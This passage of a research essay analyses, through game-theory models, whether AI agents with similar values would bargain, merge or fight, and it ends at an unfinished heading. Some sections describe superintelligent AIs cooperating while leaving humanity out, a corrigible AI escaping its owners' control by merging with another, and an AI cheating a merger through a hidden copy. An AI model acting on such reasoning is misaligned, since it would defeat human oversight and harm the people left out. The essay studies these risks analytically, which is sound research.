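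Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, replied that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves, let alone the law that protects people, so efforts to make today's legal institutions last into the age of AI would probably be futile. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues more broadly that sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably act as one, whatever their separate goals, and that people who tried to play them off against each other would fail. He expects that 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with one another but leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about the AIs' code.

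A merger matters to people because it changes what AIs would risk by robbing them. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace writes that, at first glance, creatures able to take people's property would do so whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything its owners might produce with it. She had assumed that law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but came to take Hanson's view somewhat more seriously. If AIs relied on the same property law for their own safety, breaking it would put their own property at risk too, a danger that a single merged AI would not face.

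Laws among strong agents can fail to protect weaker ones even if the strong agents never merge. One commenter who agreed with Dai observed that European powers fought each other constantly but still divided up Africa more or less peacefully. An African kingdom that had trusted in the treaties and balance of power among Europeans would have made a terrible mistake. So Hanson's hope requires both that separate AIs have laws and that they have some reason to include people in them.

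Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer one way to create such a reason in the *Virginia Law Review*. They use game theory to argue that under present law, people and AIs would each do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other side did, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They propose giving AIs basic private rights that companies already have, to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI with property and enforceable contracts would have something to lose by fighting.

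This doesn't directly answer Dai, whose argument is about how AIs deal with each other. A merged AI could still sign contracts with people. But it would no longer need courts to settle disputes with other AIs, so it would keep its contracts only if it cared about people, or while they had something to offer it or some way to hurt it.

### Would real AI systems be able to merge?

The theory treats each agent as if its utility function could be copied out and added to another's. Jonathan Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, doubts that this will be possible. He finds it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, in which case merging them is not much more plausible for AIs than for people. The common suggestion that AIs could come to trust each other by reading each other's source code sounds to him like people trying to coordinate by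 looking at each other's brain scans. It would require far better methods for understanding the inner workings of neural networks.

Dai has given several answers to this objection. He had offered merging utility functions only as an example. Two AIs could instead negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. Parents loosely do this when they raise a child, though he thinks AIs could do it far more efficiently and reliably. The AIs also wouldn't need to write their values down. If each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, they could train a new system on a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He concedes that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weighting.

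It might be impossible to isolate such a part, because it is tangled up with everything else the network does. In that case, Dai expects AIs with cleanly separable values to outcompete the others, since they could merge and coordinate better. He also thinks that AIs tend to end up with explicit values as they improve themselves, because this protects them against manipulation and gradual changes in what they want. He considers part of this bad news, since AIs with the simplest values, such as paperclip maximisers, would find it easiest to merge and to make their values explicit and protect them.

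These answers make it plausible that some possible AIs could merge, but they do little to show that the check would take little effort. In 2008 Dai imagined makers who could verify a machine's goal as they built it. If the new AI is a trained network, its makers know how they trained it but may still be unsure what it will do in situations the training didn't cover. Two AIs that had watched every step of the training would share that uncertainty, and they might also suspect each other of having influenced the data. Agents with a lot at stake would have good reason to prefer trade until they could resolve these doubts.

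Other critics accept that AIs will coordinate better than people but expect this ability to improve only gradually. If so, control over the world's AIs should also become concentrated gradually, giving people time to notice and respond. One critic predicts that people will hand over control of the world to AIs when the AIs coordinate only modestly better than people and still far from perfectly. Law and trade would then remain useful to the AIs, as they are to people who could win a fight but would rather avoid the losses.

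Another critic thinks coordination may be harder for AIs than for people. A person who breaks a promise has a body that the police can find, but a program might copy itself anywhere in the world. Very different kinds of minds might also struggle to predict each other.

Dai replies to such doubts with the general argument that AI designers can explore a much larger range of possible minds than evolution did, and that some of those minds must be far better at coordination than people are. He argues that designers will look for them, because coordinating well gives agents an advantage. He allows that designers might have to give up some of this ability to get something else they want, but sees no particular reason to expect it.

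A critic objected that cooperation isn't always an advantage, since evolution often favours creatures that take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to keep it mutual. Building a joint successor would be one such mechanism, because neither side benefits unless both hand over their resources. But an AI could cheat by keeping a hidden copy of itself and part of its wealth.

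Much of this disagreement is about timing. Dai's argument is about which minds will eventually exist, while the gradualists mainly care about who will be in charge when those minds appear. Both could be right, because early AIs might live under human law for a long time and merge later, when they no longer needed that law.

Dai himself raised the third obstacle. Many researchers want AIs to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Suppose A is corrigible and B isn't. If they build a joint successor that A's owners can alter, B has no assurance that the agreed goal will last. If A's owners can't alter it, A has escaped their control by merging. The same problem arises if both AIs are corrigible but answer to different people.

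Dai worries that owners who insist on control will lose out to rivals whose AIs are free to merge. It could also be reassuring that, as long as all the powerful AIs remain under their owners' control, none can merge without the owners' consent. In Critch's set-up, the owners make the agreement themselves and build one machine together, so corrigibility needn't prevent a merger. The owners could keep a joint power to correct the machine, but they would then have to agree on when to use it.

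### What a merger is worth to outsiders

A merger settles conflicts between its members, but most people might have no share in it. Carlsmith raised the problem these people face in the essay that stated value fragility in general form. Suppose many agents shape the future together, each with values slightly different from yours, and your values get no weight. Value fragility implies that the future would be nearly worthless to you if any one of those agents ruled alone. Carlsmith asked whether you should expect the same when they rule together.

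Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument that a future with many agents would be better, though he notes that many people feel it would. If the agents merge, their combined utility function is just one more set of values slightly different from yours. If they divide the universe and each optimises its own part, you might get separate regions of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, and care for none of them. More agents make it more likely that one shares your values, but an exact match would still be very lucky. Carlsmith also couldn't think of a convincing example in which competition helps by preventing extreme optimisation, as some people hope, since every agent would still do the best it could with the options it had.

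The bell-curve model partly answers this question, at least for some kinds of difference. Suppose everyone's scores for the available options are normally distributed with an average of zero, and any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5. A group merges its members' goals with equal weights and picks the option with the highest total score. The table shows the share of the best achievable score that a member and an outsider can each expect.

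| Agents in the merger | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 58% |
| 10 | 74% | 67% |
| 100 | 71% | 70% |

As the group grows, its members' peculiarities cancel out, leaving mostly what everyone, including the outsider, has in common. With a hundred members, having a share in the merger would make almost no difference to the outsider. If the agents instead divide the world and each follows its own taste in its own part, that future is worth 50% to the outsider, however many agents there are.

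Under these assumptions, a merged agent's values are closer to the outsider's than any member's are. This result requires the differences in values to be independent and to have no heavy tails. If each member gave a few options of its own extremely high scores, the option with the highest total would usually be one that a single member scored that way, and the outsider would get something close to average. If the members' scores were unrelated to the outsider's, as with makers of paperclips and staples, adding more members would not help the outsider.

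Averaging also cannot correct an omission that all the members share. If none of them values something the outsider values, and it competes for resources with what they want, a merged agent may reduce it as much as a single ruler would. One member who values it might be enough to preserve much of it, provided that the first units take few resources and the other members' wants have diminishing returns. Carlsmith's caution applies here too, because that member would have to value exactly what the outsider values, not something slightly different.

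## Can hidden information or weak promises cause a fight over a small difference?

There is always a deal that both agents would prefer to war, but they may fight anyway if one misjudges what the other will accept, or if the deal depends on a promise that nobody can enforce. How easily either problem leads to war between agents with similar values depends mainly on how large the stake, d, is compared with the loss from fighting, c.

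### Hidden strength

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's chance of winning a war is either 0.3 or 0.6. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A weak B will accept a share of the stake of 0.3 − c/d, and a strong B will accept 0.6 − c/d. A can play safe or take a risk, and its gains, compared with getting only B's best future, are as follows:

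1. If A offers 0.6 − c/d, B accepts whatever its strength. A keeps the rest, which is worth 0.4d + c.
2. If A offers 0.3 − c/d, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7d + c. A strong B fights, and A then expects 0.4d − c. The average of the two is 0.55d.

A does better by taking the risk only if 0.15d is more than c, so the stake d must be above about 6.7c, or 0.13 when c is 0.02. If the stake is smaller than that, A makes the safe offer and nobody fights. If it is larger, A takes the risk and there is an even chance of war, even though A knew of an offer that would have prevented it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the same trade-off between states, where a larger offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves less for the state making it.

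The threshold depends on A's beliefs. If A were 90% sure that B was weak, it would risk war at any stake above about 0.04, though the chance of war would be only 10%. But hidden strength can't cause a war between rational agents if d is less than c, because even an agent certain of victory would lose more by fighting than by surrendering.

When the stake is small, there may also be a deal that both sides prefer to war whether B is strong or weak. Suppose d is 0.1 and c is 0.02. A strong B wants at least 40% of the stake, and A would give even a weak B up to 50% to avoid a war. A mediator who knew nothing about B's army could propose giving B 45%, and both sides would be better off accepting. With these odds, such a division exists at any stake up to 6.7c.

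A may also be unsure how similar B's values are to its own. Suppose the odds of winning are known and even, but B's stake is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.9. B would settle for nothing in the first case but insist on about 48% in the second. If A's own stake is 0.03, it will offer the 48%, because what it could save by offering less isn't worth the risk of war. If its stake is 0.1, it will offer nothing and risk war. So if A's stake is small enough, there is no war in this example, even if A wrongly suspects that B's stake is large.

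### Can better rules for bargaining help?

A gambled partly because it could make a final offer. Other rules might do better, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there is a limit. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The theorem is that no rules for trading can satisfy all of these conditions:

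- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other is honest.
- Neither side ever expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Despite its honesty condition, the theorem also covers bargaining in which the parties lie. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a procedure with honest reports that leads to the same outcomes.

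In one of their examples, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible rules then produce a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. Under one such set of rules, each side names a price in secret, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 will ask for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 will offer about 0.48. Because both exaggerate, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Overall, the two sides lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

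Shrinking the stake doesn't change that percentage. If every value were a hundredth as large, the two sides would miss just as many deals, but each missed deal would do a hundredth of the harm. In the theorem, the seller simply keeps the object if no deal is made. If failure instead meant a war that did each side a fixed amount of harm, both would be more willing to agree, and if the values were small enough, every buyer and seller would accept the same fixed price.

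The theorem has several other limits. It requires the buyer's and seller's possible values to overlap, and every value within each range to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where it doesn't apply, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale. A's uncertainty about B's strength was of this simple kind, so the theorem doesn't explain that war. Efficient trade can also be possible if each side starts with half of the good. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. The theorem also assumes that neither side can check what the other says, which may not be true of AI agents.

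### Promises that a stronger agent won't keep

Hidden information about strength explains the start of wars better than their length. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's abilities and resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell adds that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain about Hitler and concluded that it could not satisfy him.

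He explains many such wars by saying that power is shifting and the side growing stronger can't promise restraint. Suppose there are two periods, each with a stake of d, and B's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second (the numbers are invented). A war in the first period settles both stakes, and each side loses c once.

1. If A attacks at once, it has a 0.7 chance of winning both periods, so it expects 1.4d − c.
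2. If A waits, the most that B can give it in the first period is the whole stake, d.
3. In the second period B could get 0.7d − c by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves at most 0.3d + c for A.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3d + c to A, and A attacks if 1.4d − c is more than this, which means that d is above 20c.

With c at 0.02, A attacks only if the stake is above 0.4. Neither side has hidden information in this example, and both can see a better outcome. If B could bind itself to give A 70% of the stake in both periods, A would get 1.4d, B would get 0.6d, and neither would suffer losses from a fight. But B will want to renegotiate once it is strong.

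Two periods are a short future, so the next table shows the stake above which A attacks when the time after B's rise is longer, again with c at 0.02. In the middle column, each side loses c once if there is a war. In the last column, the damage is permanent, and each side loses c in every period from the war onwards.

| Periods after B's rise | One-off damage | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
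| 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

If the damage from a war is brief and the future is long, A has a reason to attack even when B's values are almost the same as its own. A would lose very little in each period under B's rule, but the losses would continue forever. Similar values do much more to prevent war if war does lasting harm. Powell finds the same contrast in a model of bargaining over territory. For very patient states, a one-time loss from war becomes negligible next to an endless flow of benefits, but the loss remains significant if war destroys a fixed fraction of that flow.

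His general condition for this kind of war is that power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides have to divide minus what each could secure by force. The shift also has to be fast, because if B grew stronger slowly, it might be able to compensate A while it was still weak.

The same condition covers quarrels over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 or, for AI agents, perhaps computing hardware. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side does better to keep conceding than to fight. But handing over a mountain pass can change the balance suddenly. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything in dispute, a jump of about 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning would be enough to ensure war between patient states.

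An advantage to attacking first creates a similar problem, because an agent that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike. Suppose two equally strong agents have agreed on an even split, but a surprise attack would raise the attacker's chance of winning to 0.6. Breaking the deal would then give the attacker 0.6d − c instead of 0.5d, so it gains only if d is above 10c, or 0.2 at the usual value of c. Below that, neither agent has a reason to attack if it trusts the other to keep the peace, but either would still rather strike first than wait if it expected an attack.

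A state may also fight to escape the permanent cost of defending itself. Powell illustrates this with a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower told his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. This is less of a danger for agents with similar values, because either can give up its defences and lose at most d in each period.

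### Prizes that neither side can divide

Even when a prize can't be divided, the two sides can draw lots for it, with each side given the same chance of winning as it would have in a war. Powell concludes that indivisibility causes war only if the sides also can't commit to accepting the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

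The stake again determines whether the loser will accept the result. At even odds, surrender is better than war if d is less than 2c, so an agent with a stake that small will accept losing the draw. For a larger stake, the agents need some way to enforce the result. Without one, a lottery helps the weaker side little. If A would win a war 90% of the time and would fight whenever it lost the draw, B would get the prize only 1% of the time.

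Side payments avoid some of this difficulty, because the winner can use them to make peace more attractive to the loser. But paying in instalments is another promise that the winner might break, and an agent that cares about only one thing can't be compensated with anything else. Lotteries can also fail if one side controls the draw. Agents that trust no third party could base the draw on a natural source of randomness that both can observe.

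### Proof and conditional promises

AI agents might be able to prove things about themselves that governments can't. If B could prove its strength to A without using up resources, a strong B would have reason to do so whenever it expected better terms in return. A would then conclude that a silent B was weak, and could make the right offer whether B was strong or weak. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that A knows B can give the proof, and that the proof does B no other harm.

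*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which the option to disclose information does not prevent war. A country has an army of unknown strength and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack without knowing which. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also discover the weak point. A strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and if the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and there is a war.

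Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that determines what the agent will reveal and do based on the other agents' devices. The country's device could allow the inspection only if the rival's device ruled out a sneak attack and guaranteed a fair division. If the rival's device did neither, the country would reveal nothing and punish the rival.

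DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply, because an agent's device can require proof from the others.

The conditions are demanding. Each agent has to show that the program it reveals controls its behaviour, without also revealing its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed digital box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices decided, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They add that no present AI system or human institution has the abilities their theorem requires.

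Conditional promises would also solve the problem of shifting power, provided that they still bind B after it grows stronger. A program that commits B now gives little assurance if a stronger B can rewrite it later.

### Programs that read each other

Two agents tempted to break a truce face a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the surprise attack example, cooperating means holding back, and the dilemma arises when d is above 10c. If both agents attack, each expects 0.5d − c instead of the 0.5d it would expect if both held back.

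The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed how programs could avoid this problem. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

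This works only between exact copies. A program with one extra space in its code would be attacked, however peaceful it was. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) designed a program that doesn't require an exact match. It usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. With a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

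DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this design to agents with private information. A cheat can exploit the occasional unconditional cooperation, but their theorem limits the gain to about 2% of the highest payoff in the game if that cooperation happens 1% of the time.

### Knowing that the other agent decides alike

Reading another agent's whole program is often impractical. A neural network that took another network of the same size as its input would have to handle a far larger input than today's successful models do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that a single number can be enough for agents to cooperate, if it measures how differently they make the decision they face.

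In one example, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3 points, and a player who defects gives itself 1. Each player's owner chooses a threshold, and the player cooperates only if the difference between the two thresholds, plus a random error between 0 and 1, is no higher than its own threshold. If both owners choose 1, the players always cooperate. If one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9, that owner's player defects 20% of the time, but the other player also defects 10% of the time because the two are now less alike. On average, the owner gains 0.2 points from the first change and loses 0.3 from the second. Neither owner benefits from changing the threshold as long as cooperating gives the other player at least twice as many points as defecting gives oneself.

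Cooperation here depends on how similarly the agents make decisions. Two agents may want almost the same future but use different decision procedures, in which case the similarity number gives them no reason to trust each other. Copies of the same program could cooperate this way even if they served bitter rivals.

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated version of the game. When the networks learned only to do their best against each other, they ended up defecting. In other runs, the researchers first taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. These networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and on average they got a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating. They had cooperated almost fully before they trained against each other, so that training reduced their cooperation.

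*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that each expect the other to change its mind along with them. It measures similarity as the chance, as one agent sees it, that the other would make the same switch. If we apply this definition to the surprise attack with c at 0.02, agents with less at stake need less similarity to keep the peace. The chance has to be at least a third at a stake of 0.3, and at least 78% at a stake of 0.9.

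This reasoning is controversial, because an agent that decides to hold back doesn't cause the other to do so. Some decision theorists think the agent should ignore the connection between the two choices and defect, even against an exact copy. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking which policies the owners should choose, since changing a policy does cause a change in the number the other side's agent sees.

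The similarity score also has to be credible. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. One never cooperated at any score. But in further tests, what the score measured made little difference, and some models responded to scores that were pure noise. Someone could therefore exploit such a model by giving it a made-up high score.

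### Would smarter agents avoid these fights?

A reasoned correctly from what it knew and from what B could promise, both when it gambled on B being weak and when it attacked before B grew strong. Smarter agents should make fewer mistakes about who would win a war, but more intelligence would help here only if it gave the agents better ways to learn each other's strength or make credible promises.

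Clifton and his co-authors, in their 2022 essay on conflict between artificial general intelligences, accept that very capable agents could avoid many wars by proving facts about themselves and binding themselves to deals. But they caution that the agents might lack these abilities or have strategic reasons not to use them. The country with a weak point has such a reason, and so does an agent that hopes to gain by committing itself to a tough demand before its rival does.

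DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that computers could become much better than people at revealing how they work and making conditional promises. But these abilities may depend on more than intelligence. Networks trained by different companies may be unable to read each other's commitments, so their developers might have to agree on standards in advance.

Shifts in power could become more dangerous as AI improves, because sudden jumps in ability give a rival a reason to attack early. The agent that expects to grow stronger then has the most to gain from binding its later self, and it has to do so while it is still weak.

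## Can quarrels over fairness, or threats, wreck a deal between similar agents?

Two agents that know each other's strength and can keep their promises still have to settle on one of many possible deals. Both may sincerely offer a fair deal but mean different things by "fair".

### Four standards of fairness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B have 60 hours on a shared computer to divide, and neither gets any time if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 3 points to A and 2 points to B, and B has no use for more than 40 hours. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a fair deal, which compare each side's gain over the disagreement point:

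- The *Nash solution* is the deal with the highest product of the two gains.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained.
- The *egalitarian solution* makes the smaller gain as large as possible.
- The *utilitarian solution* makes the sum of the gains as large as possible.

| Standard | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
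| Nash | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 36 | 24 | 108 | 48 |
| Egalitarian | 24 | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Utilitarian | 60 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

Each standard has something in its favour. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units used to score each agent's outcomes. If B counted each hour as 4 points instead of 2, both solutions would divide the hours as before, but the utilitarian solution would give B 40 hours instead of none. The Nash solution also ignores options that nobody would choose. If B found a use for all 60 hours, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would raise B's share from 24 hours to 30, while the Nash solution would stay the same.

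The standards agree much more often when the two sides are in the same position. If B could use every hour and valued each as much as A does, the first three standards would give an equal split, and any split would satisfy the utilitarian standard. But agents with nearly the same values can be in different positions, for instance if one has a larger stake than the other.

Disagreeing about fairness does little harm if each side acts on its own standard. Treutlein proves that two agents acting separately, each with a smoothly curved frontier, can reach the joint Pareto frontier only if both maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. But the loss from using different weights can be small. Suppose A and B each run half the world, their values have no features in common, and each half has the squared budget from Tomasik's model. If each gives its own values a weight of 0.6 and the other's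 0.4, both get 98% of what they would get with equal weights. If each gives its own values 0.8, both get 86%. Disagreement becomes dangerous when each side treats the other's standard as an offence and punishes it.

### When agents with different standards meet

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their simplest bargaining game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1 points. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky is more equal, so players with different standards can keep choosing differently and getting nothing.

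A more complicated game takes place on a grid with two kinds of coin. Both players have to reach a cooperation coin together, while only one can take a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest total, but one player benefits more from them. A standard that penalises inequality therefore allows the other player to take a disagreement coin occasionally.

The researchers trained some agents to maximise a chosen standard and to punish a partner that seemed to be cheating, then paired agents that had trained separately. These pairs usually cooperated in games with only one obvious way to do so, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game with unequal benefits, the results depended on the agents' standards. Scores ranged from 0, meaning a breakdown, to 1, meaning the best possible result by one of the standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two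 inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped.

The gap probably arose because each agent's standard favoured itself in the first arrangement and its partner in the second. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished the partner.

They also built agents that accept either standard and switch at random when the partner follows the other one. Two of these agents scored 0.91. One flexible agent was enough to improve the worst pairing, because negotiations broke down only when the partners had no acceptable standard in common. But an agent that accepts both standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each side has a reason to be stubborn.

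This is early evidence from toy games in which the agents knew each other's rewards but had no way to discuss their standards of fairness. Maxime Riché and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the paper, have since worked on ways to limit the damage from failed bargaining without settling what is fair.

Agents with similar values lose little by giving way. If A thinks it deserves 60% of the stake and B thinks A deserves half, they are quarrelling over a tenth of it. At a stake of 0.03, that tenth is worth 0.003 to each of them, much less than the 0.02 that each would lose in the fights described earlier. An agent that weighs consequences would accept the other's standard, though one that has already bound itself to punish unfair offers might not.

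### Racing to commit

Agents may bind themselves in this way because the first to do so gains an advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

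His example with AIs uses the same standards as the table above. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the computer example, they would be fighting over 6 of the 60 hours.

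Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might not avoid this, because they have an incentive to commit before thinking it through. An agent that keeps learning may discover a rival's commitment and have to adapt to it. He also doubts that the rarity of costly fights among people is very reassuring, since an AI might bind itself permanently by changing its code and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

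A race to commit first is less dangerous when the stake is small. Suppose two equally strong agents would split a stake of size d evenly, but either can bind itself beforehand to accept no less than 60%. If only one does, the other gives way and loses 0.1d compared with the even split. If both do, they fight, and each loses 0.02 on average compared with the even split. In the equilibrium where neither knows what the other will do, each binds itself with probability 0.1d/0.02, which falls as the stake shrinks.

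| Stake (d) | Chance that each agent binds itself | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.03 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 56% |

In other equilibria, one agent always binds itself and the other always gives way, so there is no war. But in the uncertain equilibrium, war is possible however small the stake, whereas a small enough stake rules out war over hidden strength. Bolder demands make war more likely. If each agent could bind itself to take everything, the chance of war at a stake of 0.03 would rise from 2% to 56%.

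A cooling-off period might help by letting each agent see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But the agents would first have to agree to the rule, and they might then race to make commitments the rule didn't cover. In April 2025, a post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks the scheme might do no more than stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

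### Making failure less harmful

Another response is to let the agents go on disagreeing but make the result better for both. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken, and they may disagree about that. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will want to replace the game with a coin toss.

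Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken. They add a third option for player 2, "concede", which would give player 1 eight points and player 2 none. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving is always better.

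Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what happens. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise. They have similar arrangements for the other two cases.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the slips |
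|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If only the crash became milder, they could dare more often and end up worse off. In the original game's uncertain equilibrium, each player dares one time in six and expects about 2.7 points. If each player lost 2 points in a crash instead of 9 and nothing else changed, each would dare 40% of the time and expect only 2.2. With the slips, they would still dare one time in six and expect about 3.8.

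The method assumes that players drop any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, states the second assumption formally. The players must also be able to make binding commitments, and there must be room for improvement. In the example, the unused option gives the players a total of 8 points, while the best outcomes of ordinary Chicken give them 6. Without that option, no arrangement of payments between the players would give a safe improvement.

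Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell a contract to an outsider beforehand and share the price. The players promise that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash and pay the contract's holder the 24 points this saves. Each player still ends up with −9 after a double "dare", so the incentives don't change, but the players keep the money from the sale. If the buyer expects each player to dare one time in six, the contract is worth two-thirds of a point.

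A test of how often safe improvements exist used 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Letting the players make payments, or destroy some of their own winnings, made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But a game may have several, and if the players prefer different ones, they have to bargain over which to use. Payments tended to make that bargaining harder.

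*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that act through programs able to read each other. The programs make the same demands as they would without renegotiation, but if those demands clash, they switch to an outcome better for both agents. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both sides the worst payoff they could each get on the Pareto frontier, though renegotiation doesn't guarantee more than that.

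This modest guarantee protects agents well when their values are similar. The worst point for A on the frontier is B's best future, which A scores at 1 − d. If the stake d is 0.03, each agent is sure of at least 0.97, however destructive the war would have been, but if d is 0.9, each is sure of only 0.10.

Work on applying these ideas to real AI systems is at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have begun testing whether models make commitments that would rule out safe improvements later, but have very limited capacity for this.

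### How threats eat into a compromise

In a commitment race, each agent binds itself to a demand, but an agent can also bind itself to do harm unless it gets what it wants. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

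Threats can change the terms of a deal even if nobody carries them out, because the Nash solution measures each side's gain relative to the disagreement point. In the computer example, suppose A can make B lose 20 points if the talks fail, without losing any itself. The Nash solution then gives A 35 hours instead of 30. Treutlein shows that when both sides choose their threats to improve their positions, the deal can leave one of them worse off than if each had pursued its own goals without a deal.

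Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats that agents carry out. Even a few could destroy most of the value of a compromise if bad things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a compromise would be worth 0.9 to B, but 1% of the world's resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The compromise is then worth 0.44 to B, and if the share rises to 2%, its value falls slightly below zero.

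People who would never threaten anyone could also lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. Laws against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept them or that the laws would last. They say they haven't studied the subject in depth. Little work on it is public, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely.

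### Does similarity protect against threats?

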